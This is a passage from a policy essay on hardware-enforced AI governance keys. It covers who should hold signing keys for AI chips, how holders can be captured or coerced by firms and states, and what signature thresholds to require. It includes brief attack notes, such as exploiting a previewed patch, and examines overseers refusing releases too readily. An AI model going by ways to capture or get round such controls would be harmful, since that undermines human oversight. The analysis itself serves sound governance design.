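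Random assignment also needs adapting, since a key may have only one oversight holder. The holder could keep a list of qualified outside examiners and pick one at random for each major request. Gujarat's use of engineering colleges as back-checkers is a helpful precedent. The colleges knew how to take the readings, but the rules barred them from auditing these factories, so they had no future contracts to protect.

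The factories responded partly because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. An advantage of signing keys is that a device rejects an unsigned change without waiting for a regulator to act.

### Clipper's two escrow agents

An arrangement can split a key in a mathematically sound way and still leave it under one authority. In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while allowing officials with legal authority to listen in. Each chip had its own secret key. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994), written by an outside reviewer and the scheme's programme manager, explains that officials split this key into two components and gave each to a different escrow agent, an organisation that stores something on others' behalf. Investigators needed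 both components to recover the key, and NIST (1994), the US standards agency, told a Senate subcommittee that one component alone gave no information about it.

The safeguards against theft and individual corruption were elaborate. Officers from both escrow agents had to be present when technicians programmed the chips. Those officers could bring key components to a decryption machine but could not use it, and nobody needed to see a complete key.

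The two agents were NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Both departments answered to the president. NIST also employed the programme's manager, while the Justice Department sponsored the scheme, wrote the rules for releasing keys and could change those rules without public notice. In the terms used for AI keys, the scheme had a two-of-two threshold, so a burglar would have had to rob both agencies. It was still open to a common-cause failure, because a president could have obtained the keys by giving lawful-looking instructions to two subordinates.

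By June 1994, according to NIST, a government working group was considering escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists courts, commercial institutions, manufacturers and customers among the candidates. It also notes that "escrow agent" ordinarily means a disinterested outsider who is legally liable for misconduct or mistakes.

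Clipper's keys unlocked conversations, whereas a governance key authorises changes to machines, but common control poses the same problem for both. The case illustrates a design weakness rather than a documented abuse, since the agents had not yet released any operational key components when Denning and Smid wrote. The choice of agents also does not by itself explain the policy's failure. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the US abandoned key escrow, lists several explanations, including the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, legal challenges, conflicting legislation and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It adds that existing research has done little to weigh them against one another.

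### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's overseers did use their power. The nonprofit board at the top of the company had the authority to dismiss its chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he had the job back days later, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. During the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of the company had signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

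OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff, who were prepared to oppose them. An oversight holder outside the company would be in a stronger position in this respect, because the chips would keep rejecting an update it had refused to approve, however many employees objected.

An organisation chosen to hold a key would still face pressure to change its mind. Pressure to sign is more dangerous than pressure to refuse, because a holder that refuses can sign later, but a holder that signs the release of a model's weights cannot undo it. People who want the release can therefore keep trying, and they need to persuade the holder only once.

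The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Overseers cannot refuse a release they don't know about. With a governance key, the developer would have to send them a request before the device would act, though the developer could still leave out the most important facts.

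The testimony concerns Altman's candour and the directors' access to information, so this episode does not test whether a board can stop an unsafe model. Some of the testimony is also contradictory. Bret Taylor, who became a director after Altman's return and later chaired the board, testified that Altman had been forthright about conflicts of interest. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle who was right about the dismissal.

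### Comparing possible holders

No type of organisation combines deep knowledge of AI with complete indifference to what the industry wants. The entries below are judgements about typical organisations, and individual ones will differ.

| Holder | Gains from signing | Gains from refusing | Usual funding | Expertise | Likely route of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Earlier sales | Delay for a rival | Customers and investors | Models and their training | Investors who want growth |
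| Chip maker | More chip sales | Leverage over a customer | Chip buyers | Hardware and firmware | Its largest customers |
| Cloud operator | More computing to rent out | Delay for a rival cloud | Business customers | Running data centres | Large tenants, or its own stakes in developers |
| Public AI institute | Favour with ministers who want growth | Less risk of blame for an accident | Government budget | Testing models | Ministers, budget cuts and staff hoping for industry jobs |
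| Auditor | Repeat business, if the client chooses | A reputation for rigour | Client fees | Evidence and procedures | A client that can hire someone else |
| University | Research grants and access to models | Academic standing | State funds, grants and donors | Deep but narrow | Grants, and professors' consulting work |
| Civil society body | Continued access to officials and companies | Attention and donations | Foundations and members | Rights, law and affected communities | A few large donors |

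The columns for signing and refusing matter most when a holder gains much more from one than the other. A developer gains a great deal from signing its own release and very little from refusing it. A campaigning organisation may have the opposite bias, since supporters who gave money to stop dangerous AI will not welcome its approval of a new model. Having both sign is better than having either sign alone, but their opposing biases do not ensure that anyone examines the release carefully, so at least one holder has to do that technical work.

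Of the candidates, an auditor is the most influenced by the terms of its job. Audit firms in Gujarat were unreliable when factories picked them and much more reliable when a central pool paid them and colleges checked their work. Appointing a well-known audit firm would therefore do little to ensure reliable auditing until the designers had also decided who would have the power to replace it.

Civil society bodies may not need a key at all. In April 2026, Gomes proposed giving them formal seats in the oversight of AI hardware, with access to audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent review bodies. The proposal responds to concerns that governments or companies could use hardware controls to monitor legitimate research, suppress competitors or deny computing power for political reasons. Gomes also wants several parties to authorise these controls, but does not say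 that civil society bodies should be among the signers.

A seat of this kind requires less technical knowledge than a signing key and cannot delay an urgent repair. It suits reversible decisions, such as wrongly withholding a licence from a critic. The right to complain afterwards is much less useful for a release of model weights. A civil society body that is meant to prevent releases would need a key and enough engineers to use it properly.

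### Objections and terms of appointment

Critics can fairly say that an oversight holder would refuse too readily. Everyone will know who signed if an approved model later does serious damage, but the people who would have benefited from a harmless model may never find out that it was blocked. The body's mandate can partly address this by naming needless delay as a harm that the body must weigh. The body should publish its reasons for each refusal, including what evidence would change its decision, but leave out dangerous or commercially secret details. Back-checks should cover refusals as well as approvals. Any bonus should reward accuracy, as Gujarat's did, because a bonus for each fault found would encourage examiners to over-report them. Excessive caution does more damage if the body has a required seat, meaning that its signature is always necessary. If it doesn't, the remaining holders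 may be able to go ahead without it.

Funding is a harder problem. An oversight body that depends on yearly grants from developers is in much the same position as an auditor hoping that the factory will hire it again. Pooled funding weakens that dependence. Every company using the governed chips could pay a levy into a common fund, under a formula that nobody can change in response to a decision, and the fund would pay the body a fixed budget. No company could then withhold its payments in protest. The budget must cover the cost of the body's work, unlike the fees of the Gujarat auditors who charged less than it cost to take a reading.

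An endowment, a large sum given at the start, would go further, because donors cannot take it back. But it is expensive. A body that spends 20 million dollars a year and withdraws 4 per cent of its endowment annually would need 500 million dollars. The trustees must also be careful where they invest. If much of the endowment is in AI companies' shares, each refusal could reduce the body's wealth, which would give it a financial reason not to refuse.

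Secure funding alone will not keep people honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. An endowed body that no one checks could become idle or eccentric, and its donors could no longer correct it. It is therefore worth writing back-checks by outsiders into the founding documents.

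An organisation's donors can have agendas. One may have made a fortune from AI shares, while another may want all AI development to stop. Publishing the donors' names and limiting each to, say, a tenth of the budget would prevent any one of them from closing the organisation down by withdrawing funding. The limit would offer less protection if ten donors had made their money at the same company, since a fall in its share price or a change of mood among its founders could affect them all at once.

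A key holder may also sign without understanding what it is approving. Clipper's rules required investigators to certify that they had legal authority, but did not require the escrow agents to check the certification. An AI overseer with a handful of generalists might similarly read the developer's summary and sign. The terms of its appointment should entitle it to the same files and test results as every other holder, at the same time, and allow it to refuse to sign when they are missing. Publishing reasons for approvals also helps, because an organisation that cannot explain why it signed has probably not done the checking.

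The terms for individual officials need as much care as the budget. A director who needs reappointment has a reason to please whoever makes the appointment, which is the argument for a fixed, non-renewable term. But limiting terms is a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit one factory, and auditors still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. A fixed term can also make matters worse near its end, when the official has little left to lose and is looking for another job.

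Limits on later employment deal with that directly. Officials could agree not to work for, advise or hold shares in the affected companies for some years after leaving, and be paid for part of that time to prevent hardship. This would shrink the pool of recruits, because many people who can evaluate an advanced model have worked for a developer or hope to. The evidence described here doesn't show how long a ban would need to be.

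Promises like these are easier to enforce when they are in a contract. For example, katherine.eth, in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* proposes that the eight key holders on a council for the Ethereum Name Service, a naming system for blockchain accounts, sign a binding appointment agreement. They would also work under a narrower public mandate than their predecessors, with a mechanism for removing anyone who exceeds it.

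### Limiting seats by affiliation

A simpler protection is to cap how many seats one interest can hold. Arbitrum, a blockchain network that runs on top of another, Ethereum, applies such a cap to its Security Council, which shares control of keys among 12 members elected by owners of the network's tokens. Nine members together can change the network's software, and in an emergency they can do so without delay.

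*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* says that no more than three people associated with a single entity or group of entities should win election to the council. Three is the largest cap that prevents both control and a veto, because nine of the 12 members must sign a decision and any four can block it. In general, when *k* of *n* members must sign, a cap of *k* − 1 seats prevents control, and a cap of *n* − *k* seats prevents a veto.

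Token owners changed the election rules in August 2026 but kept the cap on members from any one organisation. Arbitrum DAO's explanatory page, *Security Council*, says that members now serve two years instead of one and that no organisation should have more than three members. The constitution also says voters should not elect candidates with serious conflicts of interest, such as ties to a direct competitor, and requires the council to explain each emergency action in a public report.

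The cap is weaker than it sounds, because the constitution presents it as best practice. It says there "should not" be more than three affiliated members, but gives no specific procedure for excluding a fourth who wins enough votes. The Arbitrum Foundation can, however, remove candidates who fail its compliance checks. Someone also has to decide what counts as an affiliation, and a private investment or a promise of a future job is harder to establish than employment.

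Even a strictly enforced cap would leave the members with interests in common. *Security Council Members*, a description of their duties, says each member receives $5,000 worth of the network's token every month. Members who keep the tokens gain when the price rises, regardless of who else employs them. That may be harmless when their job is to protect the network, but paying an AI oversight key holder in a developer's shares would defeat the purpose of appointing it.

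*[Constitutional] AIP: Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements* (2026), the proposal behind the 2026 changes, also lengthened the terms of members already in office, giving one group an extra six months and the other an extra year. The members had agreed before their election that this could happen, and at least one abstained from the vote because of the conflict of interest. The proposal also dropped a plan to let sitting members skip the first round of voting, after many voters objected that incumbents should have to win support again. An AI key arrangement could avoid the conflict of interest by applying any change in term length only to future appointees.

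A cap on keys under common ownership would not solve the main problem in the five-holder example, because the three companies have different owners. The cap should treat organisations that profit from the same decisions as one group and, with three of five signatures required, allow each group at most two keys. One company would have to give up its key, perhaps to an auditor paid from a common fund. But if the other three holders all leaned towards refusal, they would form a controlling group and could tighten the rules without the agreement of either remaining company. If five holders form only two groups, one group will have at least three keys, so the cap works only if the holders represent at least three distinct interests.

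## Choosing holders in different jurisdictions

Giving one company's key to an auditor would break up the commercial majority in the five-holder example. But if the auditor is in the same country as the two remaining companies, one government can still give orders to three of the five holders. Since three signatures are required, that government controls the signing key. How far holders abroad can prevent this depends on which powers the government uses.

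### What a state can do to a holder

| State's action | Result for a holder in its territory | Whether holders abroad change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compel a signature | The holder signs or faces punishment | Yes, unless the state can reach a controlling group |
| Forbid a signature | The holder's key goes unused | Yes, unless the state can reach a blocking group |
| Impose secrecy | The holder cannot tell anyone about the order | Partly: holders abroad are free to speak but may not know about it |
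| Seize equipment | The holder loses its signing device | Yes, because the other devices still work |
| Sanction foreign partners | The holder has to stop dealing with them | Often not, if those partners rely on the state's banks, software or customers |
| Apply informal pressure | The holder complies to keep a contract or goodwill | Yes, if holders abroad need nothing from that state |

If loosening the rules takes four of the five signatures, a country with two holders can block it by forbidding both to sign. Seizing signing devices also mainly blocks signatures, since police can do little with a device without the people or passwords that unlock it.

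### Britain's secret order to Apple

British law can impose secret obligations on telecommunications and postal operators. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give an operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with warrants and similar demands for data. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice. The notice can require an operator to remove encryption it applied itself, and it can be given to someone outside the UK and require action there.

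Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* obliges the recipient of a notice to comply with it. The recipient and its staff may not reveal the notice's existence or contents unless the minister permits it. For notices connected with interception or communications data, the government can ask a court to enforce both duties against people abroad. A foreign company's willingness to obey probably depends on how much business it does in Britain.

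In February 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice with worldwide scope. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data. According to the timeline in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, Apple announced later that month that it was withdrawing the feature from UK users, but kept offering it everywhere else.

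American officials objected to the notice Britain served on Apple. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recounts that the director of national intelligence ordered a legal review and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second, covering only "British users". Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, attributes the retreat to US pressure.

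Apple brought a new challenge in 2026. On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. Officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years. The notice's contents are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new users in the UK still could not turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

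Apple could confine the damage to one country by withdrawing a feature there. A key holder cannot do this, because a signature on a ruleset is valid on every chip that stores the matching public key. If Britain compelled a holder to sign, the signature would also count in Brazil, and only other holders could make it harmless, by refusing to sign.

The Act would be poorly suited to that purpose. It covers telecommunications and postal operators and exists to support surveillance, so it might reach a cloud operator but probably not an oversight body. Forcing someone to approve a ruleset would probably take a different law. The Act's secrecy rules would transfer more easily to a law that covered signing. Under such a law, the other holders could not tell a compelled signature from a willing one, so each should examine a request as carefully as if nobody had signed it yet.

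### Punishing a refusal

A government can also leave a company free to refuse its demands but penalise it for refusing. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

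The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, first threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Within days the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favour of a government-wide ban and a formal designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The designation took effect in March 2026. It covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Several agencies, including civilian ones, immediately began phasing out Claude.

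The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict, as MeriTalk reported. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a judge in California found the designation under the other statute to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one.

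The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group, describes both readings. The majority held that Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its motive, and took the statute's word "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow". The dissenting judge thought that Congress had meant covert sabotage, and warned that the majority's reading would apply to a contractor that openly enforced its contract terms.

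Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but as of 20 November it had not done so.

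If the majority's reading survives, a supplier to the US military could be given the same label for an honest refusal to sign, because withholding a signature means declining to allow something. A holder's exposure to this kind of pressure would depend more on its customers than on where it is based. A foreign developer that sells to American defence contractors might be as exposed as an American one. An oversight organisation that doesn't sell to the Pentagon would lose very little, even if it were based in Washington.

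The courts were also slow. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the first ruling on the merits came more than five months later. A holder facing a release deadline would have had to comply or refuse long before then.

### One request to several rivals

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, in which each had found new weaknesses in existing methods. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team in close contact with it.

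VandeHei (2026) also wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. He added that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that two days later, on 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI. The public therefore has no settled account of what the agency asked for or what the companies did.

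If the reports are right, two fierce competitors came under the same pressure within a few weeks, and neither had a published order it could challenge in court. In the five-holder example, officials could assemble a controlling group in a day by telephoning the developer, the chip maker and the cloud operator. Rivalry between the companies would not prevent this, because none of them would lose ground to the others by agreeing.

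The request may well have been sensible. VandeHei approved of it, and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. But a government can make a bad request through the same private channel. If some of the necessary signatures must come from organisations abroad, the government has to give those organisations reasons, because it has much less power to threaten them.

### Thor and drand

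From 1958 to 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles at Royal Air Force bases in eastern England. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer turned one key to start the launch, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. This was equivalent to a two-of-two threshold for an AI key, with one holder from each state, so either state could block a nuclear strike from those bases but not order one alone.

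The dual-key system for Thor missiles is good evidence that two governments will accept a mutual veto over something they both consider vital, and that a machine can enforce it. It is weaker evidence that such a veto can withstand coercion, because both keys were on British soil and British troops could in principle have taken the American one by force. The arrangement therefore depended on the alliance as well as on the locks. It also never faced a real disagreement between the two governments over whether to fire.

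The League of Entropy is a group of organisations that jointly produce public random numbers, which lotteries and blockchains can use without trusting any one supplier. It began in 2019 with five members: Cloudflare and Protocol Labs in the United States, the university EPFL and the company Kudelski Security in Switzerland, and the University of Chile. It has since grown to well over a dozen members.

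The members run a program called drand, and each holds a share of one signing key. Every 30 seconds on the original network, each member's computer uses its share to sign a message for that round. Anyone can combine enough of these partial signatures into a single signature, and its hash is the random number. By default, the software requires partial signatures from just over half of the computers. Filecoin, a data-storage network, has depended on drand since 2020, and the League has produced millions of signatures.

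Suppose that each of the five founders had held one share, and that producing a number had required any three shares. The American members would have held two shares and the Swiss members two, so neither country could have produced or blocked a number alone. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI governance signing key.

The League of Entropy shows that organisations on different continents can keep a shared key running for years. But its computers sign random numbers automatically, and nobody has to decide whether each one is safe. Governments also have little to gain from controlling the next number, so the League's record provides almost no evidence of how holders behave under government pressure. And since the members all use the same software, drand, a serious bug could stop them in every country at once.

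### Four ways to locate a holder

An organisation can be in several jurisdictions at once, and each gives a state a different power over it:

- **Incorporation.** The state where an organisation is registered can change its legal duties, replace the board of a public body or dissolve it.
- **Staff.** The state where the signers live can question, prosecute or detain them. It can also put pressure on their families.
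- **Device.** The state where the signing device sits can seize it or cut off access to the building. The internet's root key, for example, is kept in vaults that are all in the United States, although people from many countries take part in using it.
- **Export rules.** The state whose rules cover the hardware can stop its sale, repair or replacement. American rules can apply to equipment made abroad if it depends on American technology.

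Call the three companies' home country A, the public institute's country B and the oversight organisation's country C. The five holders might then look like this:

| Holder | Incorporated in | Signing staff live in | Device sits in | Export rules on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A | A | A | A |
| Chip maker | A | A | A | A |
| Cloud operator | A | A | B | A |
| Public AI institute | B | B | B | A |
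| Oversight organisation | C | Half in C, half in A | C | A |

The cloud operator has put its device in country B, which protects the device from country A's police but does little to prevent a compelled signature. A can still order the company's directors to approve a request, and the company's staff can operate the device remotely from A.

The oversight organisation is more exposed to jurisdiction A than its place of registration suggests, because some of its staff live there. If any staff member can sign alone, A can detain one and demand a signature. If all of them must agree, A can block signing by forbidding its residents to take part. A can also block a majority rule this way if half the staff live there, since the other half is not a majority.

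Country B has gained something too. With two devices in its territory, it could block any action that needs four signatures by seizing both.

The export column shows that every holder's device is subject to jurisdiction A's export rules. A could not use those rules to forge a signature, and existing devices would keep working if it banned sales tomorrow. But no holder could lawfully replace a broken device or get one repaired, so over a few years a ban might leave holders without working devices, as a seizure would in a day. Buying devices from suppliers in two countries would help, provided the second supplier does not depend on parts from the first.

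The cap on seats per interest should also apply to states. A state's count should include every holder it could compel to sign or stop from signing, by any combination of routes. If three of five signatures are required, each state can have at most two holders. The example meets this limit only if one company's key goes to an organisation outside country A and the oversight organisation's signers also move out of A. Close allies should count as one state wherever they are likely to act together, because holders in five different countries could otherwise all be within a single military alliance.

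These measures protect the signatures but not the chips that check them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and notes that flaws in physical defences might be even harder to spot. One of its solutions is to send everything through two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. Both processors would still need a protective enclosure that everybody trusts, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside another's.

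### What foreign holders cost

Holders in different countries will sometimes have incompatible legal duties. Publishing the reasons behind each approval, as argued for in the previous section, conflicts with laws like Britain's that forbid the recipient of an order to admit it exists. One state could also order a holder to cut off a foreign partner while another forbids it to comply. The European Union already forbids its companies to obey certain American sanctions. A founding agreement can specify which country's courts settle disputes between the holders, but it cannot exempt any of them from criminal law at home.

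Having holders in different jurisdictions will slow decisions, since lawyers in each country may have to review a request and its technical documents may need translating. The delay is tolerable for a new ruleset but dangerous for a security repair. A smaller group of holders can impose tighter limits while a repair is pending. This is more useful if the group can meet at short notice, which favours choosing holders in nearby time zones.

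Security clearances are harder to deal with. Evidence that a model is dangerous may be classified, especially if it concerns weapons or codebreaking, and a government may refuse to show it to foreigners. If the NSA's reported plan for a small coordinated team had applied to a model awaiting release, a holder abroad might have had to decide whether to sign without knowing why the agency was worried. A joint review team with clearances from several governments could help allies but would hardly help rivals.

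Including rival states would do the most to reassure the world that no single bloc can use the key as a weapon. If three of five signatures are required, one hostile holder cannot block anything alone, although a major state may demand a veto as a condition of joining. Because every holder sees a patch before the chips receive it, a hostile holder could also work out which flaw the patch fixes and attack chips that still have it. Shortening the time between review and installation reduces that danger but gives honest reviewers less time.

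### One seat for many smaller states

Five holders can represent only a handful of countries, and a new ruleset may affect chips in many more. The flexHEG proposals suggest that smaller states could share a seat. The International Monetary Fund has used a similar system for decades. Most of its member countries share an executive director with others, and the director must cast the group's votes as a block.

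If 29 states shared one of the five keys and decided by majority, 15 would have to agree before they could sign. If every state voted by coin toss, the other 28 would split evenly about 15 per cent of the time, and only then would one state's vote decide whether the group signed. The group's signature would decide the result when exactly two of the other four holders had signed, which would happen 37.5 per cent of the time if those holders also tossed coins. Together, these probabilities give each small state a decisive vote on about one request in 18. Real votes are not random, and a state that usually votes with its neighbours would be decisive less often, but it would still have more influence than it would without a share of the key.

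The seat could be easy to capture because a large power would need to win over only the 15 member states that depend most on its aid, trade or military protection. Requiring 20 votes would make capture harder, but any 10 members could then stop the seat from signing. The five holders face the same trade-off.

Somebody also has to keep the device. If the group sets up an office in one member state, that state acquires all the powers over staff and equipment described above, and its police may end up controlling a key that belongs equally to the other 28. Dividing the seat's share again among offices in several member states would prevent this but add another layer of meetings. In an emergency, 29 governments could not vote in time, so a small committee would need authority to act for them, and its members' locations would matter as much as any holder's.

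Smaller states can get some protection without a seat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if two rival blocs each build one of the paired security processors, countries outside both can trust the design as long as the blocs do not collude. This protects against hidden backdoors, but not against an open agreement between the blocs to restrict everyone else's chips. A collective seat could not block such an agreement alone either, because only three of five signatures are required. To block it, the seat's signature would have to be mandatory, at least for changes to the baseline ruleset and for any rule that treats one country's chips differently from another's. If it were mandatory only for those changes, urgent repairs would not have to wait for a slow committee of 29 governments.

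## Setting how many signatures are required

Once the designers have chosen five holders, they still have to decide how many must sign. Each extra signature required means that someone must control one more holder to capture the key, and that one fewer holder is needed to block its use. How much this matters depends on how often holders fail, and even more on whether they fail together.

### When holders fail independently

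Suppose each holder has the same chance, *p*, of failing in a given year, and one failure makes no other more likely. The chance that at least *m* of *n* holders fail is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *m* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders out of *n*. For capture, failing means falling under an attacker's control, and *m* is *k*. For blocking, it means being unavailable to sign, and *m* is *n* − *k* + 1.

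Take a three-of-five rule and a 5 per cent yearly chance that an attacker captures any given holder. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, and each has probability 0.05³ × 0.95², which comes to 0.113 per cent for all ten. The chance of losing four or five holders adds about 0.003, so the total is 0.12 per cent. Giving each holder a separate 5 per cent chance of being unavailable produces the blocking figures:

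| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The 5 per cent inputs are illustrative, since nobody has a record of how often AI governance keys fail. The results are sensitive to these inputs. Doubling the chance of capturing each holder to 10 per cent raises the three-of-five figure about sevenfold, to 0.86 per cent. If each holder were more likely than not to be captured, a majority rule would be worse than a sole holder.

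Adding holders can reduce the risks of both capture and blocking, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. A four-of-seven rule lowers each risk to about 0.02 per cent, provided the two new holders are as reliable as the existing ones and independent of them.

The yearly figures also treat theft and absence alike, although absent holders usually return and a thief can keep using a stolen key. The table overstates the danger from short absences, because two holders who are each away for one week a year will rarely be away in the same week. It understates the danger from theft over longer periods. If thieves keep every key they copy and nobody replaces the keys for ten years, the chance that a given key has been stolen rises to 40 per cent, and the chance of capture under a three-of-five rule rises to 32 per cent. Replacing all the keys every year would keep the ten-year chance of capture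 to about 1.2 per cent.

### From harms to a number

Let *H* now be the harm from a captured key and *D* the harm from a blocked one. Moving from three signatures to four prevents capture in the cases where an attacker has exactly three holders. It causes blocking in the cases where exactly two are unavailable. With the 5 per cent inputs, the second situation is 19 times as likely as the first, so the fourth signature is worth requiring only if *H* is more than 19 times *D*. The same comparison at each step gives the best threshold for five independent holders:

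| Harm from capture, relative to harm from blocking | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/6,859 | 1 of 5 |
| 1/6,859 to 1/19 | 2 of 5 |
| 1/19 to 19 times | 3 of 5 |
| 19 to 6,859 times | 4 of 5 |
| More than 6,859 times | 5 of 5 |

The bands are wide, which helps because any estimate of *H* and *D* will be rough. Someone should require four signatures whether they think wrongly releasing a model would do 99 or 2,000 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it. Renewing the hospital's licence should probably require two. The boundaries depend on how likely each holder is to fail. If that chance were only 1 per cent, the line between three and four signatures would be at 99 instead of 19, because more reliable holders make the extra signature less necessary.

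Designers can also start from a risk they are willing to accept. *DNSSEC Root Signing HowTo, Lessons Learned, and Future Impact* (Lamb, 2010) explains that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, required three of seven outside officers to use the internet's root key and five of seven to recover it from backup. In his speaker's notes, Lamb suggests choosing a number for the risk of insiders colluding, and tentatively offers "1 in a million?" If seven independent officers were the only barrier, a three-of-seven rule would meet that target only if each had no more than about a 0.3 per cent chance of being willing to collude. At 5 per cent each, the risk would be 0.38 per cent, several thousand times the target. The officers were not the only barrier, however, because ICANN's own staff also had to take part.

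Requiring more people for recovery makes sense because whoever completes it gets a working root key, and recovery should almost never be needed. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) still sets the recovery threshold at five of seven.

### When three companies fall together

These figures assume that the holders are independent, but the developer, the chip maker and the cloud operator in the five-holder example are not. Suppose that whatever captures one of them captures all three, with the same 5 per cent yearly chance. Under a three-of-five rule, that one event yields enough signatures, so the yearly chance of capture is 5 per cent, the same as with a sole holder.

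Even a much less likely common-cause failure can make the estimate that assumes independence far too low. If the five holders otherwise fail independently but there is also a 1 per cent chance of an event that compromises all three companies, the chance of capture rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Almost all the risk then comes from the shared event, and better security at each company would barely reduce it.

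One remedy is to require that the three signatures include the oversight holder's. An attacker who controls the companies then also needs the oversight holder, and the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But the oversight holder can then block everything by being absent. If absences are independent, the chance of blocking rises from 0.12 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Requiring four signatures, or giving one company's key to an independent auditor, would also help. The figures below assume that the remaining companies would still be compromised together and that the other keyholders would be compromised independently. The middle column covers the case where commercial pressure makes all the companies want to sign a bad request, so nobody needs to capture them.

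| Arrangement | Capture if the companies fall together (5% a year) | Capture if the companies all want to sign | Blocking, if absences are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 3 of 5 | 5% | 100% | 0.12% |
| Three companies, 4 of 5 | 0.49% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Three companies, 3 of 5, oversight seat required | 0.25% | 5% | 5% |
| Two companies and an auditor, 3 of 5 | 0.73% | 14% | 0.12% |
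| Two companies and an auditor, 4 of 5 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Replacing one company with the auditor cuts the risk of capture to about a seventh without making blocking more likely, which changing the threshold cannot do. With the auditor in place, a four-of-five rule does better than the required seat in every column. On this arithmetic, a required seat is mainly useful where the companies refuse to give up a key, or where the oversight holder is much harder to capture than the others. If the oversight holder's yearly risk of capture were 1 per cent instead of 5, the 0.25 per cent risk would fall to 0.05 per cent.

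A required seat has another drawback, which the table leaves out. Under a four-of-five rule, someone who wants to stop an update has to disable two holders and may not know which two would be easiest. With a required seat, they know that disabling its holder is enough. I would not be surprised if that holder attracted most of the lawsuits, break-ins and budget threats aimed at the whole arrangement.

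### How five of nine signatures belonged to one company

In March 2022, thieves took about $600 million from Ronin, the blockchain network behind the video game Axie Infinity. Money moved on and off the network through a bridge, where every deposit or withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators (Fortune, 2022). If each validator had independently had a 5 per cent chance of being captured in a given year, the chance of at least five being captured that year would have been about 0.003 per cent.

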